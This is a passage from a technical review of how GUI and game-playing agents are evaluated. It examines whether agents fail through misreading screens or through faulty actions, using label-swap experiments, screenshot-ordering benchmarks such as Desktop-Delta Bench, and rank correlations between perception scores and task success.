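Zhang and colleagues tested whether the wrong value affects actions, using Android apps and MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. The agent had to tap an element with a given label by choosing its number from a list. They swapped the text of two elements in the list but left the screenshot and the listed positions unchanged. Three open models then tapped the wrong element in 91 to 100 percent of cases, compared with at most 5 percent when the inputs agreed.

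The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's clicks with what it reported about the screen. It clicked the wrong element 65 percent of the time when it had reported the structure's value, but only 26 percent of the time when it had reported the on-screen value. They take this as evidence that the wrong click results from the wrong reading.

In all the remaining cases, however, GPT-5.4 answered that it couldn't find the element, so it never clicked the right one, even after reading the screen correctly. The success rate would be zero both for the cases where the model had the wrong value and for those where it had the right value but would have had to choose an element that the list labelled incorrectly.

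The effect depends heavily on the form of the reply. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same 256 Android items in four formats:

| The agent replies with | Errors when inputs agree | Structure followed in a conflict | Errors in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 43% | 11% | 50% |
| An element ID | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| A number in the list | 4% | 90% | 95% |
| A text label | 2% | 98% | 100% |

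When the model replied with coordinates, it made most of its errors even without a conflict, so its main difficulty was probably pointing. But it made almost no errors with text labels until the structure was wrong. The same model can therefore fail on the same screens mainly because of execution or mainly because of bad structure, depending on the reply format the developer chooses.

Some of the rise from 11 to 98 percent may come from the way the software carries out the model's reply, as with the numbered drags in Scratch, so the 98 percent figure does not directly measure what the model relied on. Suppose the model must tap "Reservations" and replies with that word. If the software looks the word up in the structure, it will tap whichever element has that name there, even if the model never consulted the structure. To tap the right element, the model would have to notice the swap and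 reply "Budget Truck".

Some faults in the structure can still mislead an agent that gives coordinates. When the researchers added an element to the list that wasn't on the screen, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave coordinates for it 84 percent of the time. Some agents, such as the web agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), can click either by element reference or by coordinates, so an evaluator has to check which the agent used on the step that failed.

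Telling the open models to trust the screenshot barely changed their clicks. A check that compared the chosen element with its pixels and searched for a better match reduced errors on the web tasks by 24 to 44 points. In *Probe to Act*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised Gemini 3 Pro's success on a web benchmark from 54.1 to 61.2 percent by letting it compare structure and pixels before acting.

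### When the first click is wrong

An agent that sees the result of a wrong click might correct it. To test this, the researchers ran each of three open models on 62 short web tasks, allowing up to six clicks per task. They swapped the labels on the first screen only and kept the labels on later screens accurate. Without the swap, the models completed 77 to 86 percent of the tasks.

Models that followed the false structure on the first screen recovered 41 to 63 percent of the time on tasks that normally needed one click, but at most 3 percent of the time on tasks that needed two or more.

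The researchers conclude that one misreading can ruin a whole task, but this may depend on the kind of task. Nearly half of the 62 tasks required clicking buttons in a set order, and the researchers attribute the failures to committing to a branch that can't be undone. An agent that enters the wrong country in an address form, by contrast, can usually go back and change it. The low recovery rate therefore doesn't show that the models failed to detect their mistakes, because they may have detected them too late to recover.

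### What a screenshot-only test misses

Suppose the address form shows "Austria", but its text description still contains the earlier value, "Australia". Given only the screenshot, a model correctly answers "Austria". During the task, it relies on the text description instead and saves the form without correcting the country. An evaluator who compares the correct answer with the failed task might wrongly blame execution, when the model actually misperceived the form's contents while working.

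The quiz and the task must therefore give the agent the same inputs. In the Scratch study, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a screenshot and an element list during the task, but their quiz asked about screenshots.

The choice of inputs can change success rates a great deal. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,910 short web tasks, such as setting a date or filtering a table. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1 percent with a screenshot, an accessibility tree and element IDs, but only 48.9 percent with a screenshot and coordinates. GPT-5.4 rose slightly between the same two setups, from 81.5 to 83.8 percent. Because the inputs and the reply format changed together, the comparison can't show whether reading or pointing caused the difference. A quiz on the screenshots would give GPT-5 mini only one score to compare with its two success rates.

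Agents that receive the page's structure as text still use the image. In *WebForge* (2026), another web benchmark, removing the screenshots lowered Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 75.9 to 59.2 percent. The agent could still complete more than half of the tasks without seeing the page.

An evaluator can cover both possibilities by asking each question twice, once with the image alone and once with everything the agent receives, and by including some items where the inputs conflict. Saving the structure from each step also helps when diagnosing a failed task, because a screenshot can't show that the text beside it was out of date. Neither precaution matters much for agents that never receive structure. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several platforms, uses screenshots alone for its main results.

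### Other models and other conflicts

The evidence for the gap comes mostly from small models. Zhang and colleagues ran four open models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, on the full set. They tested only three closed models, all from OpenAI, in June 2026 on part of the set. The action tests used short clicking tasks, and the 42 outdated web values came from only 11 sites.

Research on ordinary images also suggests that the results won't fully transfer from one model to another. *Words or Vision* (2025) described a "blind faith in text", but *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found that some models favour the image and others the text. In *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2 percent of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7 percent.

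The preference also varies by task within a single model. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) made either the image or the text harder to read and measured how far models shifted towards the other. When the image and text gave conflicting arithmetic problems, GPT-5.6-Luna shifted more if the text was damaged, but when a chart conflicted with a report, it shifted more if the chart was damaged. A gap measured on web text may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves on a dashboard full of graphs.

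Larger models don't reliably close the gap. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that larger versions of the models they tested generally favoured the image at least as often in colour conflicts, while *Bigger Is Not Better* found that larger models relied more on prior knowledge. On interfaces, which model does better depends on the kind of conflict. Qwen3-VL-30B reported only 19 percent of the missing phone elements as visible, far fewer than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its gap on web text was more than twice that of the smaller model.

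## Questions about what changed between screens

After an agent presses Save on an address form, it has to work out whether the software saved the form. If the page looks the same as before, the software may have saved the form without showing a confirmation, ignored the click or not finished yet. The agent can't tell which from one screenshot, so it must compare that screenshot with the previous one and with the actions it has taken. Several tests from 2026 therefore include questions about more than one screenshot at a time.

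### What a screenshot leaves out

Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, divide the state of a desktop into five parts. A screenshot shows only the first of them directly:

| Part | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | What appears on the screen | An open menu |
| Hidden | What an application keeps track of without always showing it | Keyboard focus, the clipboard, unsaved changes |
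| Persistent | What remains after the application closes | Saved files, attachments |
| Process | Whether programs are running properly | A word processor that has frozen |
| Task | What the user wants, including later corrections | A new recipient for an email |

When an agent edits a report and presses Ctrl+S, the text looks the same whether or not the software has saved the file. The only visible difference may be one character in the title bar. A model that overlooks it can read every word of the report correctly and still be wrong about whether the file was saved.

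Copying something to the clipboard often changes nothing on the screen, so no question about the screenshot can test whether the agent knows what it is about to paste. If the screenshot is taken before a slow application has drawn the result, the agent may conclude that a successful click failed. Some visible changes, such as a blinking cursor, mean nothing.

### Putting three screenshots in order

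Desktop-Delta Bench, published in July 2026, tests whether models can follow such changes. People carried out office tasks on a Linux desktop while a program recorded the screen and their input. The 50 recordings cover about 15 applications and focus on known problems in long agent runs, such as the skipped checks and lost hidden state that *OSWorld 2.0* found. After human review, 2,013 of 3,209 candidate items remained.

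In 463 of these items, the model sees three screenshots in shuffled order and has to sort them by time, such as an empty document, the same document with text in it, and the folder after someone has saved and closed the file. Seconds or minutes of work separate the screenshots, so the model can't rely on spotting small differences. In 105 items, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model must set it aside and order the other two. The model is told that a screenshot may be unrelated, but not whether the current item contains one.

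Three screenshots have six possible orders. If one screenshot is unrelated, six more answers are possible, since any of the three could be the unrelated one and the other two can go in either order. A model that guesses at random among all 12 answers would be right 8.3 percent of the time. A model that assumes all three belong together and guesses their order would be right 16.7 percent of the time when they do.

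Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score on the 358 items without an unrelated screenshot, at 65.1 percent. The usual margin of error is about 5 points, but it is probably larger here because many items come from the same recording. There is no human score for comparison. Reviewers kept only items with one defensible order, but their review tool showed them the correct answer, which can make an order seem more obvious.

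The models found it much easier to recognise that a screenshot belonged to the task than to place it in time. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 found 97.1 percent of the unrelated screenshots but answered only 51.4 percent of those items fully correctly. When it had set aside the right screenshot, it therefore ordered the other two correctly about 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling the models what the task was helped them spot unrelated screenshots but slightly lowered their scores on ordinary ordering.

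In 38 to 46 percent of their errors, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 repeated the order in which the screenshots appeared in the prompt. A model guessing evenly among the six orders would do so in about 17 percent of its errors. Copying the prompt's order is a flaw in how a model answers, so these errors are weak evidence of whether it can read the screens.

The items about hidden state were no harder than the others. Gemini 3.6 Flash got about 63 percent of them right, compared with 64 percent of all items. The reviewers kept only items that someone could solve from the screenshots, so these items test whether a model notices the visible traces of hidden state. The result doesn't show that models can track hidden state well. Scores were lowest on items where something changed late in a task, such as a corrected recipient or a cancelled meeting. Gemini 3.6 Flash ordered only 48 percent of those items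 correctly.

### Naming the action between two screenshots

The other 1,550 items show the screen just before and just after a single action. The model must decide whether the action was a click, a drag, a scroll, typed text or a key command, and then give details such as the position or the text. Pillai and colleagues score the type of action with F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

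The score for drags combines precision, the share of the model's "drag" answers that were right, with recall, the share of actual drags that it recognised. A perfect score is 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.96 for clicks and about 0.75 for drags. The click score is less impressive because 71 percent of the actions were clicks, so a model that always answered "click" would score 0.83. The model that recognised the most drags still missed more than a third of them.

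A drag may be hard to recognise because the pictures show only its result. If someone drags across a few words, the only change is a highlight. Key commands were also difficult, and no model gave the exact keys more than 46.4 percent of the time.

The researchers add that models locate drags well once they recognise them, but this finding depends on a generous standard. They accept errors of up to 20 percent of the screen's diagonal, which is about 440 pixels on a full HD screen. A drag that far off would miss almost any target in Scratch.

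An agent doesn't normally need to guess what it just did, because it chose the action. It does need to know the result, such as whether a block attached after a drag. A low score on these items shows that a model has trouble connecting a visible change with its cause, which may or may not affect how well it judges results.

### The same kinds of questions on web pages

*EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test made from existing recordings of people using websites. Its 3,000 questions are divided equally among ordering three to five screenshots, naming the action taken between two of them, and choosing which of two screens came next. The best of 28 model configurations, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, ordered 58.3 percent of the sets correctly, compared with 8.0 percent for random answers. This score isn't directly comparable with the desktop score, because two thirds of the sets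 contain four or five screenshots.

The ordering questions depend on the images. When Yang and colleagues replaced the screenshots with black rectangles, the ordering score of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 28.1 to 7.4 percent. Its score for naming the action fell less, from 57.5 to 43.1 percent, because a model can do fairly well by guessing the most common action.

When models had to choose the next screen, they easily rejected a wrong option taken from another recording. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so 99.7 percent of the time, but it was right only 67.9 percent of the time when the wrong option came from at least three steps ahead in the same task. Many models scored about 50 percent on these harder questions, roughly the same as guessing, and GPT-5 mini scored only 38.7 percent. It may have tended to choose whichever screen showed more progress towards the goal. An agent that does this might overestimate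 its own progress.

The main results also understate what some models can see, because the researchers shrank every screenshot to at most 512 pixels on its longer side. At 1,024 pixels, seven of the eight Qwen models they retested ordered more sets correctly, and one model's accuracy rose from 31.1 to 41.0 percent. The larger images didn't consistently help models choose the next screen, so small text can't explain all the errors.

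### Good agents with poor ordering scores

In the Scratch study, models did well on static questions and badly on tasks. Desktop-Delta Bench shows the opposite. Its creators chose models that had done well on OSWorld, where an agent works on a live desktop, and most of them still ordered screenshots badly:

| Model | OSWorld tasks completed | Triples ordered correctly (best setting) |
|---|---|---|
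| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.0% | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.2% | 43.0% |
| Holo3.1-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 37.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 34.9% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash and Holo3.1 are less than 3 points apart on OSWorld but 33 points apart on ordering. The researchers took the OSWorld scores from published results instead of running the benchmark themselves, so differences in software and settings may affect the comparison. But these differences are unlikely to explain how a model completes four in five desktop tasks while putting only a third of the triples in order.

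One likely reason is that the test is harder than an agent's usual work. An agent receives its screenshots in order, so it never has to sort them, and it usually has to compare only the latest two. In the test, a single swapped pair makes a whole triple wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 78.8 percent of the individual pairs right, well above its score for complete triples.

An agent can also use its action history to judge what changed. If it pressed Ctrl+S, it can infer that the file is probably saved even if it can't read the title bar. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) treats the history of an agent's actions and observations as an input to its decisions because the current screen shows only part of the state.

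Having the history doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well, however. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, built 800 pairs of situations in Android apps. Both situations in a pair have the same screen and the same next action but different outcomes. Pasting, for example, produces whatever text the user copied earlier. The researchers tested three small models that predict the next screen, and counted how often each got both outcomes in a pair right:

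| Information given to the model | Both outcomes right |
|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% |
| The full history as well | 5–16% |
| Notes on the history, using the best existing agent memory tested | 31–37% |
| The true hidden state | 70–89% |

The zero is inevitable, because a model that gives one answer to identical inputs can't be right about two different outcomes. The other rows show that the history contained useful information, which the models often failed to extract. Sometimes the notes correctly recorded what had happened to two files, but a model still mixed up the files. These models have about 8 billion parameters and were trained to predict screens, so larger agents may use their history better.

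Live agents may also get information that a static test does not provide. The software described in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tells the model whether it delivered a click or keystroke, then takes a new screenshot 0.8 seconds later. *EchoPath* (2026) lets a checking model use evidence such as a newly completed download, and instructs it not to infer success from assumed keyboard focus. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a second model checks the screen while the agent is reasoning, just before it acts, and afterwards. The agents that produced the OSWorld scores may have had none of these aids, but they could all look at the screen again or repeat a step.

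Repeating a step is often harmless, which limits how quickly errors add up over a long task. An agent that wrongly thinks a file is unsaved can save it again, and OSWorld scores only the final state. An agent that misjudged one result in ten would complete about 4 percent of 30-step tasks if every misjudgement caused failure, but about 74 percent if only one misjudgement in ten did.

For these reasons, a low perception score doesn't prove that perception limits an agent's success. The agent may seldom need the abilities the score measures, or it may be able to recover from its errors. Recovery may be less likely in longer tasks, where an error has more chances to do lasting damage. Models have also improved at such tasks since July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a newer model, reports OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also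 in Desktop-Delta Bench. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Astra's figure as a partial score, so it isn't the share of tasks completed.

### When misread changes do cause failures

Some agents fail because they misread what changed between screens. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined 223 failed OSWorld runs by an agent based on GUI-Owl-32B. After each action, the agent compared the screens before and after to decide whether the action had worked. The researchers attributed 61 of the failures to errors in this decision. In 43 of those, about a fifth of all the failures, the model misidentified what had changed. In the other 18, it identified the change correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

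They then divided the check into two steps. First, a program marks the areas of the screen that changed, and the model describes the changes without being told what the action was meant to achieve. The model then judges whether the action succeeded. This raised the success rate of the GUI-Owl agent from 37.8 to 44.9 percent, and the average gain across four models was 5.94 points.

In one comparison, marking the changes without the separate description raised success only from 37.9 to 38.1 percent, while the separate description without the marks raised it to 42.1 percent. The model could evidently detect many of the changes when it had to describe them, but missed them or failed to use them when it went straight to a verdict. An evaluator who asks "What changed?" might therefore get a better answer than the one the agent relied on while working.

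This is much better evidence about the cause of failure than an ordering score, because it comes from the agent's own runs and the remedy improved results on the same tasks. But this agent failed most of its tasks, and misread changes could account for a quite different share of failures in an agent that completes 80 percent.

### Targets that are not on the screen yet

Sometimes the agent has to change the screen before it can see what it needs. In a chat program, the Reply button may appear only when the pointer is over a message. *IGG* (interactive GUI grounding; Kim, Son and Oh, October 2026) tests this with 601 tasks in imitations of 16 familiar applications. The agent has at most eight actions to scroll, hover, wait, open a panel or move something aside, and then click the target.

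People succeeded in 94.6 percent of their attempts on a sample of 21 tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.4 percent of the full set, and the best open model in 31.6 percent. To find out why, Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B different kinds of help:

| Help given | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8% |
| The type of action needed, such as a drag | 33.9% |
| A description of the procedure | 56.9% |
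| The target already revealed | 81.9% |

The last row is close to an ordinary grounding test, so a good score there doesn't show that the model can find a hidden target. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is executing the interaction that reveals the target. But a description of the procedure provided about half of the total gain without making the model any better at using the mouse, so much of the difficulty must have been in knowing what to do and where.

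The failed runs support this reading. Qwen3-VL never attempted a drag in the 59 failed tasks that needed one, and it didn't scroll in 207 of the 247 that needed scrolling. An agent that never tries the necessary step has either chosen the wrong action or not realised that something is hidden, and neither is an execution failure. Precise movement was also a problem, and even with the procedure spelled out, the model solved none of eight tasks that required moving an obstruction.

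*Chart the Invisible* (2026) describes a similar habit in phone agents, which often click a wrong but visible target when the right one is hidden. Marking the parts of the screen that scroll increased task completion by 27.6 percent. The marks showed that there was more to see but didn't reveal the target.

Even GPT-5.5 completed only 37.9 percent of the tasks with moving content, such as a rotating advertisement, while people succeeded 97.8 percent of the time. The model took about 21 seconds per action on these tasks. If the advertisement kept rotating while the model was thinking, the target could have gone before the click arrived. A question about a static screenshot would not detect this problem, because the screenshot doesn't change while the model is thinking.

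### Changes that no screenshot records

Something important can also appear and vanish between two screenshots. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents DynamicGUIBench, a set of 149 live desktop tasks built around such events. A warning may interrupt the work, a list may change order, a video may briefly show information the agent needs, or the task may depend on a recent selection that is no longer visible.

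The best existing agent tested, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1 percent of the tasks. The same model completed 25.8 percent of ordinary OSWorld tasks, so it was a weak agent even on those, and most of the others also used models from 2025. A system that recorded the screen continuously and picked out useful frames reached 22.1 percent. The selected frames alone raised the score to 17.4 percent, a difference of three or four tasks, and most of the remaining gain came from having GPT-5.4 mini review the agent's progress.

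In one task, a "Cache Error" message briefly appeared with an instruction to click Refresh. The ordinary agent missed it and kept clicking the Login button. Its clicks landed where it intended, but none of its saved screenshots showed the message. An evaluator who later quizzed the model on those screenshots might find that it read them all correctly, and wrongly blame execution for the failure. To find the real cause, the evaluator would need a screen recording or a log of the messages the software displayed.

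## Comparing static scores with task success across models

An evaluator can also give many models both a perception test and a set of interactive tasks, and check whether the scores rise together. If agents fail mainly because they misread, the models that read best should usually complete the most tasks. GUI Knowledge Bench compared answers and tasks one item at a time. In Desktop-Delta Bench, some agents with similar OSWorld scores differed widely in how well they ordered screenshots. Other benchmarks test reading, reasoning and acting separately in similar environments, so evaluators can also compare these skills.

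### From screen questions to live tasks

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, arranged their tests in four levels. The first has 3,582 multiple-choice questions about screenshots, and the second has 3,574 instructions to locate an element. The third and fourth consist of live tasks, 719 that stay within one application and 248 that involve several. The agents receive screenshots but no structure. These are the results with a limit of 50 steps per live task:

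| Agent | Screen questions | Grounding | Tasks in one application | Tasks across applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 39.2% | 74.3% | 25.3% | 8.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | not tested | 64.3% | 23.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.3% | 41.8% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 2.9% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37.7% | 4.7% | 8.0% | 5.5% |

The first column averages the scores for easy, medium and hard questions. The models rank quite differently on this average than on the live tasks. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a large model trained to operate interfaces, did badly on the questions but completed more tasks than any other single model.

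An agent that works from screenshots can hardly complete a quarter of its tasks without reading the screenshots, so the questions probably measured something besides reading. Claude 3.7 wrote the first draft of every question and its answer, yet scored only 39.1 percent on the easy ones. Some replies were hard to parse automatically, which could have lowered the scores of models that didn't answer in the expected form. Faulty questions can't explain scores this low, because when Wang, Wu and colleagues checked 900 questions by hand for the supplement to *MMBench-GUI*, they discarded 9.45 percent and made small edits to another 4.78 percent.

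The scoring formula gives a correct answer only (*m* − 1)/*m* of a point, where *m* is the number of options. With four to six options, even a perfect model would score between 75 and 83.3 percent. InternVL3-72B scored 83.57 percent on the easy iPhone questions, slightly above that range, so the published scores may not follow the formula exactly.

Grounding scores match live task success much better. The five models in the table rank in the same order on grounding as on tasks in one application, except that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 swap the bottom two places. Two random orderings of five models would agree at least this closely one time in 24.

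Wang and colleagues identify grounding as the main bottleneck, and they tested this by combining models. When GPT-4o chose the steps and UI-TARS-1.5-7B located the targets, success on tasks in one application rose from 9.4 to 26.6 percent. Having GPT-4o plan for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, instead of letting UI-TARS plan for itself, added only 3.6 points. They conclude that better planning helps little once an agent can locate its targets.

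The first result is good evidence that poor grounding held GPT-4o back. The comparison with planning is less convincing, because the two changes weren't equally large. Replacing the locator raised grounding accuracy from 3 to 64 percent. Nobody measured how much better GPT-4o plans than UI-TARS, which was also trained to plan interface tasks. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 4.5 points between two agents on this many tasks, so the true benefit of the better planner could be zero or twice the reported figure.

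The researchers also say that task success rises roughly linearly with grounding scores. For agents planned by GPT-4o, however, they have results for one locator with a grounding score near zero and two with scores around 65 percent, so they have no evidence of what happens in between. The supplement lists newer models with grounding scores of up to 84.6 percent but doesn't give their results on live tasks.

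Wang and colleagues count locating an element as perception, while the usual convention counts it as part of acting. The same result therefore shows a perception failure by GPT-4o under their scheme but an execution failure under the usual one.

For tasks across applications, several models also had no command for switching browser tabs, so Wang and colleagues didn't run them on the 47 web tasks. The published averages count those tasks as failures, which better reading or more accurate clicking would not have prevented.

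### Games in which the true state is known

A game program stores the position of every piece, so an evaluator can get a reliable answer key without asking people to label screenshots. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) uses this method in ten games for two or more players, including Hanabi, Overcooked, Pong and a simple form of poker. Each game has 400 perception items taken from actual play, about details such as positions and the state of the game. The benchmark also tests whether models can predict other players' next moves and how well the models play. A play score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches a strong reference agent.

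| Model | Perception | Predicting moves | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.9% | 46.6% | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 without thinking | 84.5% | 29.0% | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.1% | 40.4% | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking | 80.5% | 29.6% | −0.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 74.7% | 36.3% | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 67.8% | 26.4% | −6.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' perception is adequate but their reasoning and decisions are poor. But o3 still misread about one item in seven, and the best model on Overcooked read only 72.9 percent of items correctly. People averaged 62.7 when playing, twice o3's score.

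A rank correlation summarises how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the 15 models in *VS-Bench*, the squared rank differences between perception and play add up to 166.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.70, so models with better perception tended to play better. The correlation between predicting moves and play is higher, at about 0.86.

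Older models did not always follow this pattern in individual games. Wang, Zhuang and Wu (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?*, introduced LVLM-Playground, which covers six games from tic-tac-toe to chess. It separately tests whether a model can copy the board into a grid of symbols, answer multiple-choice questions about it, propose a legal move, and play. The chess results of three models were:

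| Model | Copying the board | Answering questions | Legal moves | Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 48.5% | 50.9% | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.4% | 65.6% | 13.3% | 32.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 41.4% | 31.3% | 12.7 |

GPT-4o was the least accurate model at copying the board but had the highest play score. That score rewards valid moves and captures as well as wins, and a model loses after three invalid moves. GPT-4o may know enough chess to suggest plausible moves without recognizing every piece.

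Its copying score of 27.1 percent may also be a poor measure of what it saw. Two small open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3, have exactly the same score, which suggests that all three often gave the same stock answer, such as an empty board. On the 15-by-15 board of Gomoku, GPT-4o scored 1.3 percent, far below the 33.2 percent for random answers, and the researchers report that it often said it could not parse the images. Other models returned a grid of the wrong size. Failures like these affect a test that requires a long written grid much more than a game that requires one move at a time.

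*See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) found a similar reversal in three Atari games. Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the best of three models at listing objects with their coordinates, scoring 0.715 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it played worst when it received only the image. GPT-4o scored 0.124 on the listing test and played best.

The explanation seems to be that Claude didn't use what it could report about the objects when it chose its moves. When it had to list the objects first and could then see the list while choosing a move, its score rose from 0 to 12 in Breakout, the same as with a perfect list, and from 80 to 150 in Space Invaders. GPT-4o's own list was much less accurate, and its score in Space Invaders fell from 130 to 65 with it. Each condition was run only twice, but the results illustrate how a model's answers about what it sees can be a poor guide to how well it uses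 that information when it acts.

### Thirteen models and a correlation of 0.34

*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to claiming directly that perception and play are separate abilities. In the study, models wrote programs to play 16 browser games, including Tetris, Snake and Flappy Bird. One part of each program reads the state of the game from the screen, and another decides what to do. The researchers scored the two parts separately for 13 models. The rank correlation between the "observation" and "strategy" scores was 0.34 (*p* = 0.255). If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about a quarter of the time.

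Tong and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two scores capture largely independent abilities. The result is too uncertain for that. To find the range of correlations compatible with it, the usual method first converts the correlation to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.34) / (1 − 0.34)) ≈ 0.354

The 95 percent margin on this scale is 1.96/√(*n* − 3), or 1.96/√10 ≈ 0.620. The range is therefore −0.266 to 0.974, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.26 to 0.75. The true range is slightly wider for rank correlations, so the lower end is closer to −0.3.

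The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, a weak negative one or a strong positive one. With thirteen models, the correlation would have to be about 0.55 for the range to exclude zero, and a correlation of 0.34 would need about 34 models. The same calculation for *VS-Bench* gives a range from about 0.3 to 0.9, which overlaps with most of the upper half of the range here, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

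The strategy scores were also noisy. In Doodle Jump, one model's program averaged 763 points with a standard deviation of 841. Such noise pulls a measured correlation towards zero, even if the underlying abilities are closely related.

More fundamentally, the correlation between observation and strategy scores doesn't compare perception with success. To score strategy, Tong and colleagues gave each program a correct description of the game, so the model's own code for reading the game couldn't affect the result. A program could get full marks even if its model had failed the observation test. This is a sensible way to measure strategy, but the correlation shows only whether models that are good at writing code for reading the game are also good at writing code for playing it.

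For two models, the researchers also ran the programs with their own reading code:

| Model | Strategy score with correct description | Strategy score with own reading code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.255 | 0.013 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.600 | 0.052 |

Errors in reading alone evidently made most of the programs useless and ruined nearly every attempt. An evaluator who relied on the correlation might wrongly conclude that perception hardly matters in these games.

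However, these reading errors come from the programs. A model may correctly identify a ball as yellow and still write code that looks for the wrong range of colour values. Tong and colleagues report errors of this kind.

### When every model reads well

A low correlation can also result from testing models that are too similar, a problem statisticians call restricted range. Height is useful in basketball, but among players who are all about two metres tall, it may do little to predict who scores most.

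The poker results in *VS-Bench* are an extreme case. Five models answered every perception item correctly, but their play scores were 36.4, 27.3, −3.1, −7.1 and −40.2. Perception can't explain any of these differences, because it didn't vary, but the luck of the cards may explain some of them. Even so, all five models would presumably play worse if they couldn't identify the cards.

The effect is easy to calculate if two scores have a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter throughout. Suppose their correlation is *r* in a varied group, and that a narrower group has only a fraction *u* of the original spread in perception scores. The correlation in the narrower group is then

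*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If the correlation across the full range of models is 0.7 and the spread of static scores shrinks to a third, the correlation falls to 0.31. With 13 models, that would be hard to distinguish from zero, even though the role of perception has not changed.

The observation scores in the program-writing study ranged only from 0.34 to 0.53, far below a perfect score of 1, so the study couldn't show how much a very accurate reader would gain. An easy perception test has the opposite problem when the newest models all score close to 100 percent. Harder questions can restore the spread, provided they still test reading.

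A narrow range of task success causes the same difficulty. Four of the 15 models in *VS-Bench* played worse than chance overall. When almost every agent fails, even large differences in perception may not affect task scores.

### General ability as a common cause

A high correlation between perception scores and task success can reflect general differences between models. Models with more training and better data tend to improve at many things together, including reading images, following instructions, planning and producing coordinates, so perception and success can rise together even if better perception would not help any of the models. This could explain the close match between model rankings on AgentVQA's spatial questions and on SpatialWorld. The match would still be useful as a quick way to predict which model will do best, but not for identifying why the weaker ones fail.

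One partial remedy is to ask whether perception still goes with success among models that are equally good at something else. *VS-Bench* allows a rough attempt, because it also scores the prediction of other players' moves. The rank correlations are about 0.70 between perception and play, 0.63 between perception and prediction, and 0.86 between prediction and play. The correlation between perception and play with prediction held constant is

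(0.70 − 0.63 × 0.86) / √((1 − 0.63²) × (1 − 0.86²)) ≈ 0.4

The association is much weaker after this adjustment, and with 15 models the range of uncertainty includes zero. The adjustment may also remove part of a real effect of perception, because models have to read the game to predict a move.

Changing one thing about a model is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's perception score was 81.1 percent with thinking and 80.5 percent without, but its play score rose from −0.6 without thinking to 18.1 with it. The two Gemini 2.5 entries in *VS-Bench* differ in the same way. Since perception barely changed, the improvement must come from something else, perhaps better use of what the models had already seen.

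Xu and colleagues also replaced the images with text descriptions in a board game, a card game and a video game. The models that reason before answering did only slightly better on average and remained far below the reference agents. Most of their shortfall in these three games therefore came from something other than reading the image. These results don't establish whether the same is true of Overcooked, where the perception scores were much lower.

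### Rule errors on boards read correctly

*Seeing Without Understanding*, presented at ICML 2026, uses board games to test each model's perception, grasp of rules and ability to think ahead separately. Models failed to apply the rules correctly even when they had read the board perfectly. They were also much better at checking whether a completed move had been legal than at predicting whether a future move was possible. Stronger versions of the models and step-by-step instructions didn't solve these problems.

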